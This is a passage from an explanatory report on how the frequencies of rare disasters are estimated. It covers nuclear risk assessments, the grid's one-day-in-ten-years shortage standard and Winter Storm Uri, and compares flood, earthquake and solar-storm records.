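Safety improvements are a better explanation, because the historical average includes reactors from before the reforms. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette replied that insurers routinely find stable patterns in losses even though their clients learn from accidents. In their data, the accident rate fell after Chernobyl and then stayed roughly constant, but the tail of the severity distribution did not become thinner. However, Chernobyl and Fukushima happened outside the United States, so they are weak evidence about American reforms.

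Later work suggests that the most room for improvement is outside the reactor's own machinery. In *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power*, Ayoub and Sornette (2022) attributed 95% of the risk to factors that originate outside the plant. They calculated that new designs focused on these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one per 300 years of worldwide operation.

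### Failure paths nobody listed

A PRA adds up the frequencies of the accident sequences that its analysts listed. Any sequence they left out adds nothing to the total, however likely it is, and experts often leave some out. A bigger model reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. According to Wheatley and colleagues (2018), the PRA for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has more than 200 initiating events, 4,260 fault trees and over 10,000 pages of documentation, yet nobody can prove that its list of sequences is complete. They cite a study which found that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses in the United States between 2000 and 2010.

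Analysts have often added failure paths only after an accident or a new study revealed them. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables that controlled safety equipment. WASH-1400 gave only a cursory analysis of the fire's implications, and detailed fire models came later. Early PRAs also concentrated on reactors at full power. Around 1990, a French study found that the risk during shutdown and low-power operation could be just as high under some conditions, and the NRC then commissioned similar studies of two American plants. Siu and colleagues accept that PRAs are incomplete but argue that a systematic search finds combinations of failures that less formal methods would miss.

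The uncertainty range around a PRA result usually reflects doubt about the listed sequences, such as how often a pump fails, and doesn't automatically widen to allow for missing sequences. An omission matters more when the calculated risk is small. If the listed sequences add up to 1 in 100 a year, an omitted sequence with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year adds only 1%. If they add up to 1 in a million a year, the same omission makes the true frequency about 100 times the calculated one.

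Comparisons between designs are less sensitive to this problem. If an omitted sequence is equally likely under two designs, leaving it out lowers both estimates by the same amount and does not change which design is safer. Wheatley and colleagues (2018) therefore consider PRA more useful for comparing options than for estimating absolute risk.

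## What does the "one day in ten years" electricity standard measure?

Grid planners also combine the failure rates of individual power stations to calculate how often a region will have too little electricity to meet demand. In most of North America, they aim to limit such shortages to an average of one day in ten years.

The standard limits the loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) to 0.1 days a year. LOLE is the expected number of days a year on which supply falls short of demand. A day counts the same whether the shortage lasts 15 minutes or 24 hours, and whether operators have to cut off one district or half a state.

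The standard covers shortages of generation, including those caused by a lack of fuel. It does not cover cascading failures or damage to power lines, so the Iberian blackout of 2025, the Berlin arson attack and the wrecked lines in Puerto Rico would not count. A day can count even if nobody loses power, because some planners include days on which operators would have to take emergency measures, as Stephen, Tindemans and colleagues (2021) note in *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric*.

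### From plant failures to LOLE

For each day, the planner calculates the probability that the working plants cannot meet that day's peak demand. LOLE is the sum of these probabilities over the year:

LOLE = Σ P(available capacity on day d < peak demand on day d)

To find the probability for one day, the planner lists every combination of working and failed plants, and multiplies the plants' individual probabilities to get the chance of each combination. Three plants have eight combinations. A real grid has too many to list, so computers add the plants to the calculation one at a time or simulate thousands of years with random failures.

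Suppose a grid has three equal plants that each fail 5% of the time, and any two can meet demand. A shortage occurs if at least two fail. If failures are independent, its probability is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

If demand is the same every day, LOLE is 2.6 days a year, 26 times the limit. A fourth plant would reduce it to 0.18 days, still above the limit, and a fifth would reduce it to 0.011 days, well below the limit.

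Suppose that on one day in a hundred, extreme cold raises each plant's chance of failure to 50%. With three plants, the probability of a shortage rises by a factor of 1.7, to 1.22%. The probability of losing all three rises by a factor of 11, from 0.0125% to 0.137%. The cold also makes extra plants much less useful.

| Number of plants (two needed) | Shortage days a year, independent failures | Shortage days a year, with cold days |
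|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.70 |

A planner who assumed that plants fail independently would expect five plants to run short on one day in 91 years, but they would actually run short on about seven days in ten years. Correcting the average failure rate hardly helps, because the cold days raise it only from 5% to 5.45%. With that rate, a calculation that assumes independence still gives an LOLE of only 0.015 days per year for five plants.

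### Days or hours?

Nobody knows exactly why the industry chose one day in ten years. Calabrese, an engineer at the New York utility Consolidated Edison, published an early version of the calculation in 1947. In 1950 he suggested a limit of one day in about 50 years, according to Stenclik's *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024). That limit counted only shortages that remained after operators had lowered the voltage to reduce demand. Without the voltage reductions, it was equivalent to about one day in 5.6 years. Calabrese also wanted each utility to set its own limit based on local conditions.

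The industry settled on one day in ten years during the 1960s. Milligan (2021), in *Resource Adequacy*, calls it a "nice round number", and Stephen and colleagues call it arbitrary. A 2011 paper quoted by Stenclik suggests the standard may have lasted because customers rarely complain about the reliability it provides.

Early planners had little computing power, so they checked only the peak hour of each working weekday, about 254 hours a year, or 3% of the total. Each of these hours stood for a whole day, which caused confusion when planners later began to model every hour. Some read "one day in ten years" as 24 hours in ten years, or 2.4 hours a year.

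The hourly version is much less strict. Stephen and colleagues point out that a grid could meet it with one-hour shortages on 24 different days in ten years, while the daily version allows only one day with a shortage. The two are equivalent only if every shortage lasts a full day. In a simulation by PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, an LOLE of 0.1 days a year corresponded to 0.3 hours of shortage a year. The hourly version's limit of 2.4 hours a year would have allowed eight times as much.

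Many European countries set their limits in hours. Great Britain, France, Belgium and Poland allow an average of three hours a year, ten times the figure in PJM's simulation.

### Do real plants fail independently?

Planners have traditionally calculated a single failure rate for each plant from about five years of its records, then assumed that each plant fails independently of the others, at the same rate in every hour of the year. Murphy, Apt and colleagues tested this assumption in *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* (2018), using four years of data covering about 85% of North American generating capacity.

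Apt, Murphy and colleagues shuffled blocks of each generator's history 1,000 times to remove any tendency for generators to fail at the same time. In most regions, more capacity failed at once in the real record than in the shuffled ones. *Electric Power Generator Reliability and Natural Gas Reliability*, their 2019 presentation, reports that this was true even without Hurricane Sandy and the cold wave of January 2014. On 7 January 2014, 22% of PJM's capacity was unavailable.

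Temperature explains many of these joint failures. In *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, Murphy, Sowell and Apt used 23 years of PJM data to estimate how each generator's hourly chance of failing or recovering varied with temperature and demand. In very cold weather, every type except nuclear failed more often than the standard method assumes, especially gas and diesel generators. In very hot weather, every type did worse.

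They then compared weekly simulated failures with real ones from 2016 to 2018, which they had not used to fit the model. The correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the standard method. Over the full record, the standard method would have provided too little reserve in about ten events and more than needed most of the time.

The temperature model still underestimated the failures of January 2014, when many gas plants could not get fuel. Apt and colleagues studied fuel-shortage failures between 2012 and 2017 and concluded that most of the affected plants went short because customers with higher priority got the fuel first. They could link only about 200 of the 6,200 failures to reported pipeline incidents, although the reporting is patchy. Some plants with guaranteed fuel contracts also ran short.

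Planners can allow for joint failures by requiring a larger reserve margin, the amount by which capacity exceeds forecast peak demand. Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020), in *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability*, calculated that temperature effects raised the margin PJM needed in 2018/19 from 15.9% to 22.9%. PJM had bought enough capacity for a 26.6% margin, which was sufficient by either calculation.

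PJM has since changed its method. For each simulated day, it now draws plants' performance from real past days with similar temperatures, according to Graf in *Resource Adequacy Risk Modeling and Capacity Accreditation in PJM*. If many plants failed together on one of those days, they also fail together in the simulation. The method's weakness is that it has very few extremely cold days to draw from.

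### Winter Storm Uri

In February 2021, extreme cold during Winter Storm Uri caused the largest deliberate power cuts in United States history. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had an average of 34,000 MW of generation out of service for more than two days, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC. That was nearly half of the highest winter demand ERCOT had recorded.

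To prevent a total collapse, ERCOT ordered utilities to disconnect customers for 71 hours, with up to 20,000 MW cut off at once. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. *A multi-stage probabilistic framework to estimate gas-fired generator performance* (2026) links the storm to more than 200 deaths.

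Independent failures would almost never cause losses on this scale. If a grid has 400 equal plants that are each out 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least 120 are out at once is less than 1 in 10^27. In Texas, the same cold froze equipment at many plants and disrupted their fuel supply. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021).

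Plant owners had also overestimated how much cold their equipment could withstand. About 81% of the freeze-related outages occurred at temperatures warmer than the plant's stated design limit for cold, according to the federal report quoted in Fox Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*. A planner who relied on those limits would have expected most of the affected plants to keep running.

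Estimates of how rare the 2021 Texas outage was depend on what they count. FERC described it as the fourth time in ten years that cold-related plant failures had threatened American grids, though the others were much less severe. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) simulated the Texas grid with 71 years of weather data and found that 2021 produced the largest shortage since 1950. One event in 71 years suggests a return period of about 71 years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13 to 2,800 years.

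Even that ranking depends on the assumed temperature at which gas plants fail. Raising it from −8.8 °C to −5.8 °C roughly doubled the total modeled shortage over the 71 years, from about 6 to 13 million MWh. ERCOT's outage data were not good enough to determine how failures at individual plants depend on temperature, according to the study.

Older cold spells also suggest that Texas should expect dangerous cold more than once a century. Stenclik describes a simulation that used 40 years of past weather to test a future Texas grid with more wind and solar power. The five riskiest days came from cold spells in 1982, 1985 and 1989, and a shortage was certain on two of those days. The simulated grid differs from the one that failed in 2021, so these dates do not give a return period for Uri.

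The return period of the cold also differs from that of the blackout, because better-protected plants can keep running at the same temperatures. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that FERC and NERC found far fewer plant failures in the winter of 2025/26. They said better preparation and power transfers between regions helped avoid deliberate blackouts during bitter cold in early 2026. This is encouraging, but one winter is not enough to show how the plants would perform in another storm like Uri.

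### Measuring size and duration

LOLE gives very little indication of how much harm a shortage does, as three recent events show.

| Event | Days counted | Hours | Energy not supplied | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2020 | 2 | 6 | 2,700 MWh | 1,072 MW |
| Texas, February 2021 | 4 | 71 | 990,000 MWh | over 20,000 MW |
| Southeastern US, December 2022 | 2 | 7 | 40,000 MWh | 5,400 MW |

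Texas had twice as many shortage days as California but went without 367 times as much energy. If a disaster like Uri happened once every 50 years and there were no other shortages, LOLE would be 0.08 days a year, which meets the standard. Two shortage days like California's every 25 years would give the same LOLE.

Expected unserved energy (EUE), the average amount of electricity per year that customers want but cannot get, distinguishes between these cases. In the example, EUE is 19,800 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year for the Texas-style disasters and 108 MWh a year for the California-style shortages. Australia uses this measure and limits unserved energy to 0.002% of demand, equivalent to about ten minutes a year without power for every customer.

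The choice of measure can change which season looks riskier. In PJM's simulation, 67% of the shortage days were in summer, but 68% of the unserved energy was in winter. A planner who looked only at LOLE might buy equipment that helps on hot afternoons but does little during a long cold spell.

EUE is still an average, so many small shortages can produce the same figure as one severe shortage. Planners can limit the worst cases directly with two measures from finance. To apply them to duration, they take the longest shortage in each simulated year and rank the years. Value at risk (VaR) at the 97.5% level is the duration that the longest shortage exceeds in only 2.5% of years, or about one year in 40. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average length of the longest shortages in those years.

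Suppose a planner simulates 1,000 years. In 24 of the worst 25 years, the longest shortage lasts 10 hours, and in the other year it lasts 71 hours. If the next-worst years also reach about 10 hours, VaR is about 10 hours and CVaR is 12.4 hours. If the 71-hour shortage lasted a month instead, VaR would stay the same, but CVaR would rise to about 38 hours. CVaR therefore includes the severity of the worst disaster, but a single simulated event can change it greatly, which is the same problem Ahmad and Dobson found with outage costs.

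### Should the standard change?

Batteries strengthen the case for using other measures alongside LOLE. They can cover a shortage of a few hours but run out during a long one, so they remove many small events from LOLE and leave the most harmful ones. How operators use batteries can also determine whether a grid meets the standard. In one simulation of Texas that Stenclik reports, LOLE was 0.08 days a year if batteries discharged as soon as a shortage began, and 0.11 if they spread their energy out to reduce the depth of the shortage. Only the first result meets the standard, although unserved energy was 725 MWh a year in both.

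In an informal poll of more than 175 specialists and other interested people, 73% thought new criteria were justified. By 2024, Texas and the Pacific Northwest were developing standards that combined limits on the frequency, size and duration of shortages.

The main objection to tail measures is that they require probabilities that are hard to estimate because the events are so rare. In a 2023 ERCOT simulation, for example, only 1% of shortages exceeded 13,500 MWh, but the shortage during Winter Storm Uri in 2021 was 73 times that size. A limit based on the simulation's worst 1% would not ensure that the grid could survive a comparable disaster, although the simulation did not have to reproduce the conditions of 2021.

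Stenclik therefore recommends stress tests as well. The planner chooses a plausible event, such as a repeat of a past cold spell with limited gas supplies, and checks whether the grid could cope. This doesn't require estimating the event's probability, but someone still has to decide which events are plausible and how much to spend on surviving them.

The other objection is cost. Murphy and colleagues calculated that PJM's extra capacity in 2018/19 was justified only if avoiding a shortage was worth about $700,000 per MWh, roughly a hundred times the value grid operators normally use. A stricter limit on ordinary shortages could therefore cost more than it is worth.

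Even so, preventing disasters is not necessarily too expensive. Another gas plant may freeze along with the existing ones, while insulation, more secure fuel supplies and power lines to regions with different weather can reduce joint failures. Adding outage size and duration to the standard makes sense if it leads planners to compare these options, but not if they only buy more of the same plants.

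### NERC's forecast for the next decade

NERC assesses the risk of electricity shortages across North America every year. *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Moura and Hegerle, 2026), the 2025 edition, rates each region's risk for 2026 to 2030. The ratings use the one-day-in-ten-years criterion together with limits on unserved energy and on the amount of demand cut off, so NERC already considers more than LOLE.

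Forecast growth in summer peak demand over the next ten years was 70% higher than in the previous edition. The main concerns Moura and Hegerle listed included plant retirements, extreme weather, dependence on gas, and the connection of very large electricity users such as data centres.

The consultancy Grid Strategies argues that NERC's assessment overstates the risk. The demand forecast may be too high because developers may ask several utilities to supply the same proposed data centre, and may never build it. The supply forecast is uncertain too. NERC distinguishes approved power plants from "prospective" ones, which are at an earlier stage of planning. Leaving out every prospective plant would exaggerate future shortages, but some may never be built, so counting them all could understate the shortages.

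A high rating is therefore a warning about what could happen if demand grows as forecast and too few new plants open, rather than a prediction of blackouts. Moura and Hegerle describe demand growth as increasingly uncertain, and a 70% revision in a single year supports that view. Some owners have already postponed plant closures, which reduces the risk of a shortage. Slower demand growth than forecast would leave larger reserve margins, but a severe cold spell could still disable many plants at once.

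## How are the frequencies of floods, earthquakes and solar storms estimated, and are they firmer?

Floods, earthquakes and solar storms can all cause long outages, and records of each go back further than any consistent record of blackouts. An estimate of how often they occur, such as a "100-year flood", may therefore be firmer than a "100-year blackout". This depends on the hazard, and on whether the planner needs the frequency of the hazard itself or of the outages it causes.

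### Fitting a curve to a river's floods

US federal agencies share a standard method, which England, Cohn and colleagues (2018) set out in *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency*, better known as Bulletin 17C. The analyst takes the largest flow of each year at a river gauge and fits a log-Pearson Type III distribution to these annual peaks. This is a bell curve for the logarithms of the flows, with an extra parameter for skew, or lopsidedness. It was already the base method in earlier federal guidelines, according to the Hydrology Subcommittee's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*. The flow with a return period of T years is:

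log Q_T = m + K × s

Here m is the mean of the logarithms and s is their standard deviation. K depends on T and on the skew, and analysts look it up in a table or compute it. A short record gives a poor estimate of skew, so analysts average that estimate with a regional value from many gauges. They also screen out unusually small annual peaks, because the largest flow of a very dry year can distort the upper end of the curve.

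The gauge record from Fishkill Creek at Beacon, New York, shows how uncertain the estimate can be. Its 24 annual peaks from 1945 to 1968 range from 28 to 249 cubic metres per second (m³/s). With flows in m³/s, m is 1.82, s is 0.246 and the skew is 0.73. K is therefore 2.84 for a 100-year flood, which gives a flow of about 330 m³/s. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 220 to 670 m³/s, but this interval is too narrow because the formula treats the skew as known. According to USGS, Bulletin 17C introduced a better method for calculating confidence intervals.

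The estimate depends heavily on the two largest floods in the record, which peaked at 249 and 234 m³/s in successive years. Without those two years, the 100-year flow would be only about 150 m³/s.

The interval for the 100-year flow is still much narrower than the one for the 100-year blackout. The Western grid's 22-year record is about as long, but its estimate of the 100-year blackout's size varies eightfold within two standard errors of α, compared with threefold for the flow. This is mainly because floods have a thinner tail. For very large flows, the Fishkill curve falls roughly as a power law with an α of nearly 5, while α for blackouts is about 1.

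The same interval is much wider when converted to return periods, running from 31 years (220 m³/s) to roughly 900 years (670 m³/s) on the fitted curve. The record gives the size of the 100-year flood to within a factor of about two, which is useful to someone building a flood wall. But a utility whose substation floods at 330 m³/s needs to know how often that flow occurs, and the record gives only a very rough estimate of that.

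### Floods from before the gauge

Bulletin 17C can also use floods that nobody measured, because its Expected Moments Algorithm accepts ranges as well as exact flows. Suppose a town's records show that no flood reached the bridge deck in the 80 years before the gauge opened, and that reaching it would have required a flow of 300 m³/s. The analyst enters each of those years as "below 300". The algorithm fits a curve to the measured peaks, uses it to calculate the average contribution of the unmeasured years, then refits it and repeats until the answer stops changing.

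Sediment can extend the flood record by centuries or even thousands of years. Large floods leave fine sand and silt in sheltered places such as caves and the mouths of side streams. Geologists radiocarbon-date plant remains in these layers and use a hydraulic model to calculate the flow needed to reach them. Trees also provide evidence of past floods, but over a shorter period. England and colleagues show junipers beside the Crooked River in Oregon that were pushed over by the flood of 1861–62 and later grew upright branches.

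Undisturbed ground can also show that floods are rare, and no grid has evidence of this kind. If no flood has covered a river terrace for 1,000 years, the rule of three implies that such floods occur less often than about once in 330 years, at 95% confidence.

Longer records make the estimate much more precise. If Fishkill Creek had 200 years of gauged peaks with the same mean, spread and skew, the 95% interval would shrink to 280–400 m³/s. Two centuries of sediment would help less, because sediment records only the largest floods, the dates are approximate and the river may have deepened or moved its channel since.

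### Earthquakes

Small earthquakes are common enough to count, and the Gutenberg-Richter relation links their frequency to that of large ones:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

The Gutenberg-Richter relation is log₁₀ N = a − bM, where N is the number of earthquakes a year of magnitude M or more, a measures how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1. If b is 1, each one-unit increase in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A region with one earthquake a year of magnitude 5 or more would then have one of magnitude 7 or more every 100 years on average. The interval would be 63 years if b were 0.9 and 158 years if b were 1.1.

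The distribution of earthquake energy has a tail as fat as that of blackout sizes. An earthquake one magnitude higher releases about 32 times as much energy, so the tail index α for energy is b/1.5, or about 0.67. But seismologists can use physical limits that grid engineers lack. A fault's length and depth limit how large its earthquakes can be, and its slip rate limits how often they can occur.

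The slip rate is the average speed at which the two sides of a fault move past each other. Geologists measure it from features that the fault has cut and moved apart, such as stream beds, and check it with satellite positioning. If a fault moves 20 mm a year on average and a large earthquake releases 3 metres of slip, such earthquakes must occur about every 150 years. With a slip rate of 15 to 25 mm a year and a slip of 2 to 4 metres, the interval could be from 80 to 267 years. Slow, harmless creep along the fault would lengthen this interval.

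Slip rates are much less useful for predicting when an earthquake will happen. On the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield, California, moderate earthquakes struck in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. Seismologists expected the next one by 1993, but it came in 2004.

A seismic hazard analysis uses earthquake rates to estimate how often shaking at a site will exceed a chosen level. For every possible earthquake, the analyst multiplies its yearly frequency by the chance that it would exceed that level at the site, then adds up the results. If a nearby fault produces a large earthquake every 150 years with a 20% chance of exceeding the level, and a smaller one every 10 years with a 1% chance, shaking exceeds that level about once every 430 years.

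Experts disagree about fault slip rates, maximum magnitudes and how fast shaking fades with distance, so the analyst runs the calculation with each plausible model and takes a weighted average of the results. For example, a model with a 50% weight might give strong shaking once in 2,500 years, one with 30% once in 1,000 years and one with 20% once in 250 years. The weighted average frequency is then once in about 770 years, and the 20% model contributes more than 60% of that frequency. A small change in its weight therefore affects the estimate more than a large refinement of the model with the most weight.

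Weighting models does not help if they all leave out the same thing. Before March 2011, Japan's official forecasts for the coast off Tohoku covered earthquakes only up to about magnitude 8, but the one that struck that month was magnitude 9. Geologists had already found sand carried inland by a great tsunami in 869, but the forecasts did not yet reflect this evidence.

### A repeat of the Carrington event

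A geomagnetic storm begins when a cloud of magnetised gas ejected by the Sun hits Earth's magnetic field. The disturbed field drives currents through the ground and into long power lines. These currents overheat transformers, lower the voltage and trip protection equipment (Oughton, Hapgood and colleagues, 2018, *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure*). In March 1989 a storm collapsed Quebec's grid and left six million people without power for nine hours.

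The usual benchmark for extreme solar storms is the Carrington event of September 1859, which disrupted telegraphs across the world. Scientists measure storms with the Dst index, the average drop in the horizontal magnetic field near the equator, in nanoteslas (nT). A storm in 1989 reached 589 nT, and most studies put the 1859 storm at about 850 nT. Continuous Dst data begin in 1957 and contain no storm as strong as the 1859 one, so researchers who use them to estimate how often such storms occur have to extrapolate.

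In 2012 the physicist Pete Riley extrapolated from a power law fitted to storm data and estimated the chance of another Carrington event at about 12% per decade. Riley and Love's *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017) put it at 10.3% using a power law and 3.0% using a lognormal, a more than threefold difference due only to the choice of curve. *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (2019), by Moriña, Serra and colleagues, put it at 0.92%. Their test rejected a power law for the tail of the distribution (p < 0.0001) but not an exponential (p = 0.1).

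The two models' estimates differ more for larger storms. An early estimate put the 1859 storm at 1,760 nT. For a storm of that size, Riley's power law gives a probability of 1.5% per decade, about an eighth of his figure for 850 nT. The model of Moriña and colleagues gives 0.0005% per decade, less than a thousandth of their figure for 850 nT.

Tail shape does not explain all of the difference between the estimates. *On the lognormality of historical magnetic-storm intensity statistics* (2015) also fitted a lognormal, but its estimate of 1.13 storms a century means a chance of about 11% a decade, as high as the power-law estimates. Chapman, Horne and Watkins (2020), in *Using the aa Index Over the Last 14 Solar Cycles*, found an exponential tail but a chance of 0.7% a year, or about 7% a decade. They used the aa index, a cruder magnetic index that goes back to 1868, and converted its yearly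 extremes into Dst values.

| Estimate | Years of data | Tail | Chance per decade (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | – | Power law | 12% |
| *On the lognormality* | 1957–2012 | Lognormal | 11% (4–21%) |
| Riley and Love | – | Power law | 10.3% (0.9–18.7%) |
| Riley and Love | – | Lognormal | 3.0% (0.6–9.0%) |
| Chapman and colleagues | 1868–2017 | Exponential | 7% |
| Moriña and colleagues | 1957–2017 | Exponential | 0.9% (0.5–1.9%) |

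Older storms suggest that the lowest figure is too low. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (Hayakawa, Cliver and colleagues, 2023) uses magnetic records and sightings of aurorae to estimate that the 1872 storm reached at least 834 nT. It also cites an estimate of 907 ± 132 nT for a storm in May 1921. Moriña and colleagues assumed that no later storm had matched the one in 1859. Their model implies only about 1.4 storms above 800 nT in the 1,000 years after one occurs, but there seem to have been two in the 62 years after 1859.

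Systematic magnetic measurements began in the 1830s. Three such storms in the roughly 190 years since then imply a 15% chance per decade, with a 95% interval of 3% to 37%. Counting only the 1859 storm lowers the estimate to 6.3% per decade, with an interval from under 0.1% to 23%, according to slides from the US National Academies.

One difficulty is that the strength of the 1859 storm is uncertain. *On the uncertain intensity estimate of the 1859 Carrington storm* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 964 nT with the most extreme reading from an observatory in Bombay and 866 nT without it. Raising the threshold from 850 to 964 nT lowers the estimated frequency by about 30% under Riley's power law and quadruples the average time between storms in the model of Moriña and colleagues.

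Estimates of the 100-year storm vary less. *On the lognormality* gave 880 nT. *Some experiments in extreme-value statistical modeling of magnetic superstorm intensities* (Love, 2019) gave 542 nT, using a lognormal distribution with an upper limit. *Extreme-event magnetic storm probabilities derived from rank statistics of historical Dst intensities* (Love, 2021) gave 663 nT, using records back to 1902. All three models Love fitted in the 2021 paper described the data well, and standard tests could not show which was best.

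Physical theory also leaves the frequency of extreme solar storms uncertain. *Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2026) finds that storm strength levels off as the solar wind becomes extreme. It also finds that a Carrington-class storm requires less extreme solar wind than several earlier studies had estimated, so such storms may be more frequent than previously thought. A study that NASA reported the same year found that a similar levelling-off, in currents in the upper atmosphere, is an illusion caused by measurement error. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right.

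Polar ice preserves traces of the largest bursts of solar particles, much as sediment preserves traces of floods. But *36Cl Concentrations from Polar Ice Cores Set New Constraints on the Carrington Event* (2026) found no rise in one such trace, chlorine-36, for 1859, the year of the largest magnetic storm on record. That storm apparently came without an exceptional particle burst, so ice cores are a poor guide to how often magnetic storms threaten power grids.

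### The official British estimate

In 2025 the UK government put the chance of a severe space weather event at 5–25% within five years, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). That equals a return period of 17 to 97 years, or a 10–44% chance per decade. The government's planning scenario includes at least one event about the size of the Carrington event, so the low end of the official range is near the top of the published estimates for an event that size.

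The official range is also higher than the science behind it suggests. The National Audit Office's account of the scenario cites *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026). The worst case in that document is expected every 100 to 200 years, according to Space.com's *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*. This would be a chance of about 2.5% to 5% in five years. The official range fits lesser storms better. Chapman and colleagues found a 4% chance a year of a storm above 500 nT, which is 18% in five years.

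The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, was more concerned about consequences than frequency. It found that the government understands some direct effects well, such as local power cuts, but not how failures would spread between sectors. The government does not know how many errors solar particles would cause in digital systems, how transport would cope with intermittent satellite navigation, or how the public would react. Its estimate of the economic cost, about £9 billion, is uncertain for the same reasons. The government also has no figure for its total spending on the risk and has not decided how much disruption it is willing to accept.

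Knowledge of the grid is improving. Early results from a new assessment suggest that parts of the electricity system are less vulnerable to the direct effects than experts had thought, but that the system increasingly depends on telecoms and data services. The transmission operators plan to increase the number of monitors on the British network from four to more than 100.

### From hazard to outage

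To get from the frequency of a hazard to the frequency of a long outage, engineers need to know how likely the equipment is to fail and how long repairs take. A fragility curve gives the chance that a piece of equipment fails at each wind speed, water depth or level of shaking. The usual form is:

P(failure at x) = Φ(ln(x/θ) / β)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the level at which half the units fail, and β measures how gradually the chance of failure rises around θ. Engineers base these curves on laboratory tests, damage in past disasters, computer models or judgement alone.

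Suppose half of all substations of a certain type fail at a ground acceleration of 0.5 g (half the acceleration of gravity), and β is 0.4. The table treats each level of shaking as a separate kind of earthquake.

| Shaking | Return period | Chance of failure | Chance that repair takes over a week | Return period of a very long outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 100 years | 1.1% | 10% | 91,000 years |
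| 0.4 g | 500 years | 29% | 30% | 5,800 years |
| 0.8 g | 2,500 years | 88% | 80% | 3,600 years |
| Total | | | | 2,100 years |

An error at any step of the calculation changes the total. If half the substations actually fail at 0.3 g, a very long outage occurs about once in 1,100 years, even though the earthquakes are the same. If spare transformers cut each repair probability to a tenth, it occurs about once in 21,000 years.

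Real fragility can differ a lot from the design figures. In Texas in 2021, most of the freeze-related failures happened at temperatures the plants should have withstood. The calculation for one substation is also a poor guide to a whole region, because an earthquake damages many substations at once and their repairs then depend on the same crews and spare parts.

The links between hazard and outage are even weaker for solar storms. The voltage a storm induces depends on the underlying rock as well as the storm (*Magnetic storms and geoelectric hazards*, Love, Bedrosian and colleagues, 2026). Love, Lucas and colleagues calculated in *Mapping a Carrington storm* (2025) that a Carrington-class storm would produce from 0.05 to 30.3 volts per kilometre within Virginia, a 600-fold range.

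Repair times are the largest unknown. Studies that Oughton and colleagues reviewed used restoration times ranging from one hour, for a real outage in Malmö, Sweden, in 2003, to four to ten years, for a hypothetical national disaster in the United States. USGS describes disruption of days or weeks as the worst case. The British scenario includes local outages of up to a day where equipment trips, and of several months where transformers are damaged. The frequency of very long outages therefore depends more on whether a solar storm trips transformers or destroys them than on whether it comes once in 100 or 200 years.

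Warnings can also reduce the damage by giving operators time to switch off vulnerable transformers. Oughton and colleagues estimated that a 100-year storm would cost Britain up to £15.9 billion with no forecasts, £2.9 billion with the forecasts available in 2018 and £0.9 billion with better ones. They built this storm by repeating and shifting data from 1989 without making it stronger, so the figures may be too low for a Carrington event.

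### When the climate changes

A return period calculated from old records applies to the climate at the time. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, which tends to make the heaviest rain heavier. River floods don't always get larger, because drier soil and less snow can offset the extra rain.

A modest change in flood size can greatly change flood frequency. If every annual peak on Fishkill Creek became 20% larger, today's 100-year flow would occur about once in 60 years. If the flow distribution had a tail as fat as that of blackout sizes (α = 1), the same increase would shorten the 100-year return period only to 83 years. Flood frequencies are more sensitive to such changes because floods have a thinner tail, which also makes their sizes easier to estimate.

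When the annual chance of a flood changes over time, the chance over a long period has to be calculated year by year. If the annual chance rises steadily from 1% to 2% over 30 years, the chance of at least one flood is about 36%, compared with 26% if it stays at 1%. Fitting a flood-frequency curve that changes over time takes a lot of data, and discarding the older years instead leaves a shorter record. Dams, drainage and new buildings also change floods, sometimes faster than climate change does.

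Climate change has no comparable effect on large earthquakes or solar storms. Plate movements are steady over thousands of years. The Sun's activity varies more, with a cycle of about 11 years and slower changes over longer periods. Riley and Love warned that their estimates could be upper limits if the Sun was entering a quieter period.

### Which figures are firmer?

| | Length of record | Physical theory | Comparable sites | Stability |
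|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods | Decades to over a century; far longer with sediment | Good for flow, weaker for extreme rain | Thousands of gauges | Changing with climate and land use |
| Earthquakes | About a century of instruments; thousands of years on some faults | Strong for long-run rates, weak for timing | Many faults, few with long records | Steady over thousands of years |
| Solar storms | Dst since 1957; other magnetic records since the 1830s | Incomplete | One planet | Varies with the solar cycle |
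| Large blackouts | A few decades | Disputed | A few large grids, all different | Changes with demand, equipment and rules |

Flood estimates are clearly firmer than blackout estimates where a river has a long gauge record, similar rivers nearby and little change upstream. Earthquake estimates are firmer near well-studied faults, because slip rates rule out some earthquake frequencies that the statistics alone would allow. For both hazards, the advantage shrinks at return periods much longer than the period the evidence covers. For example, estimating a 1,000-year flood from 24 years of peak flows is as much an extrapolation as estimating a 100-year blackout.

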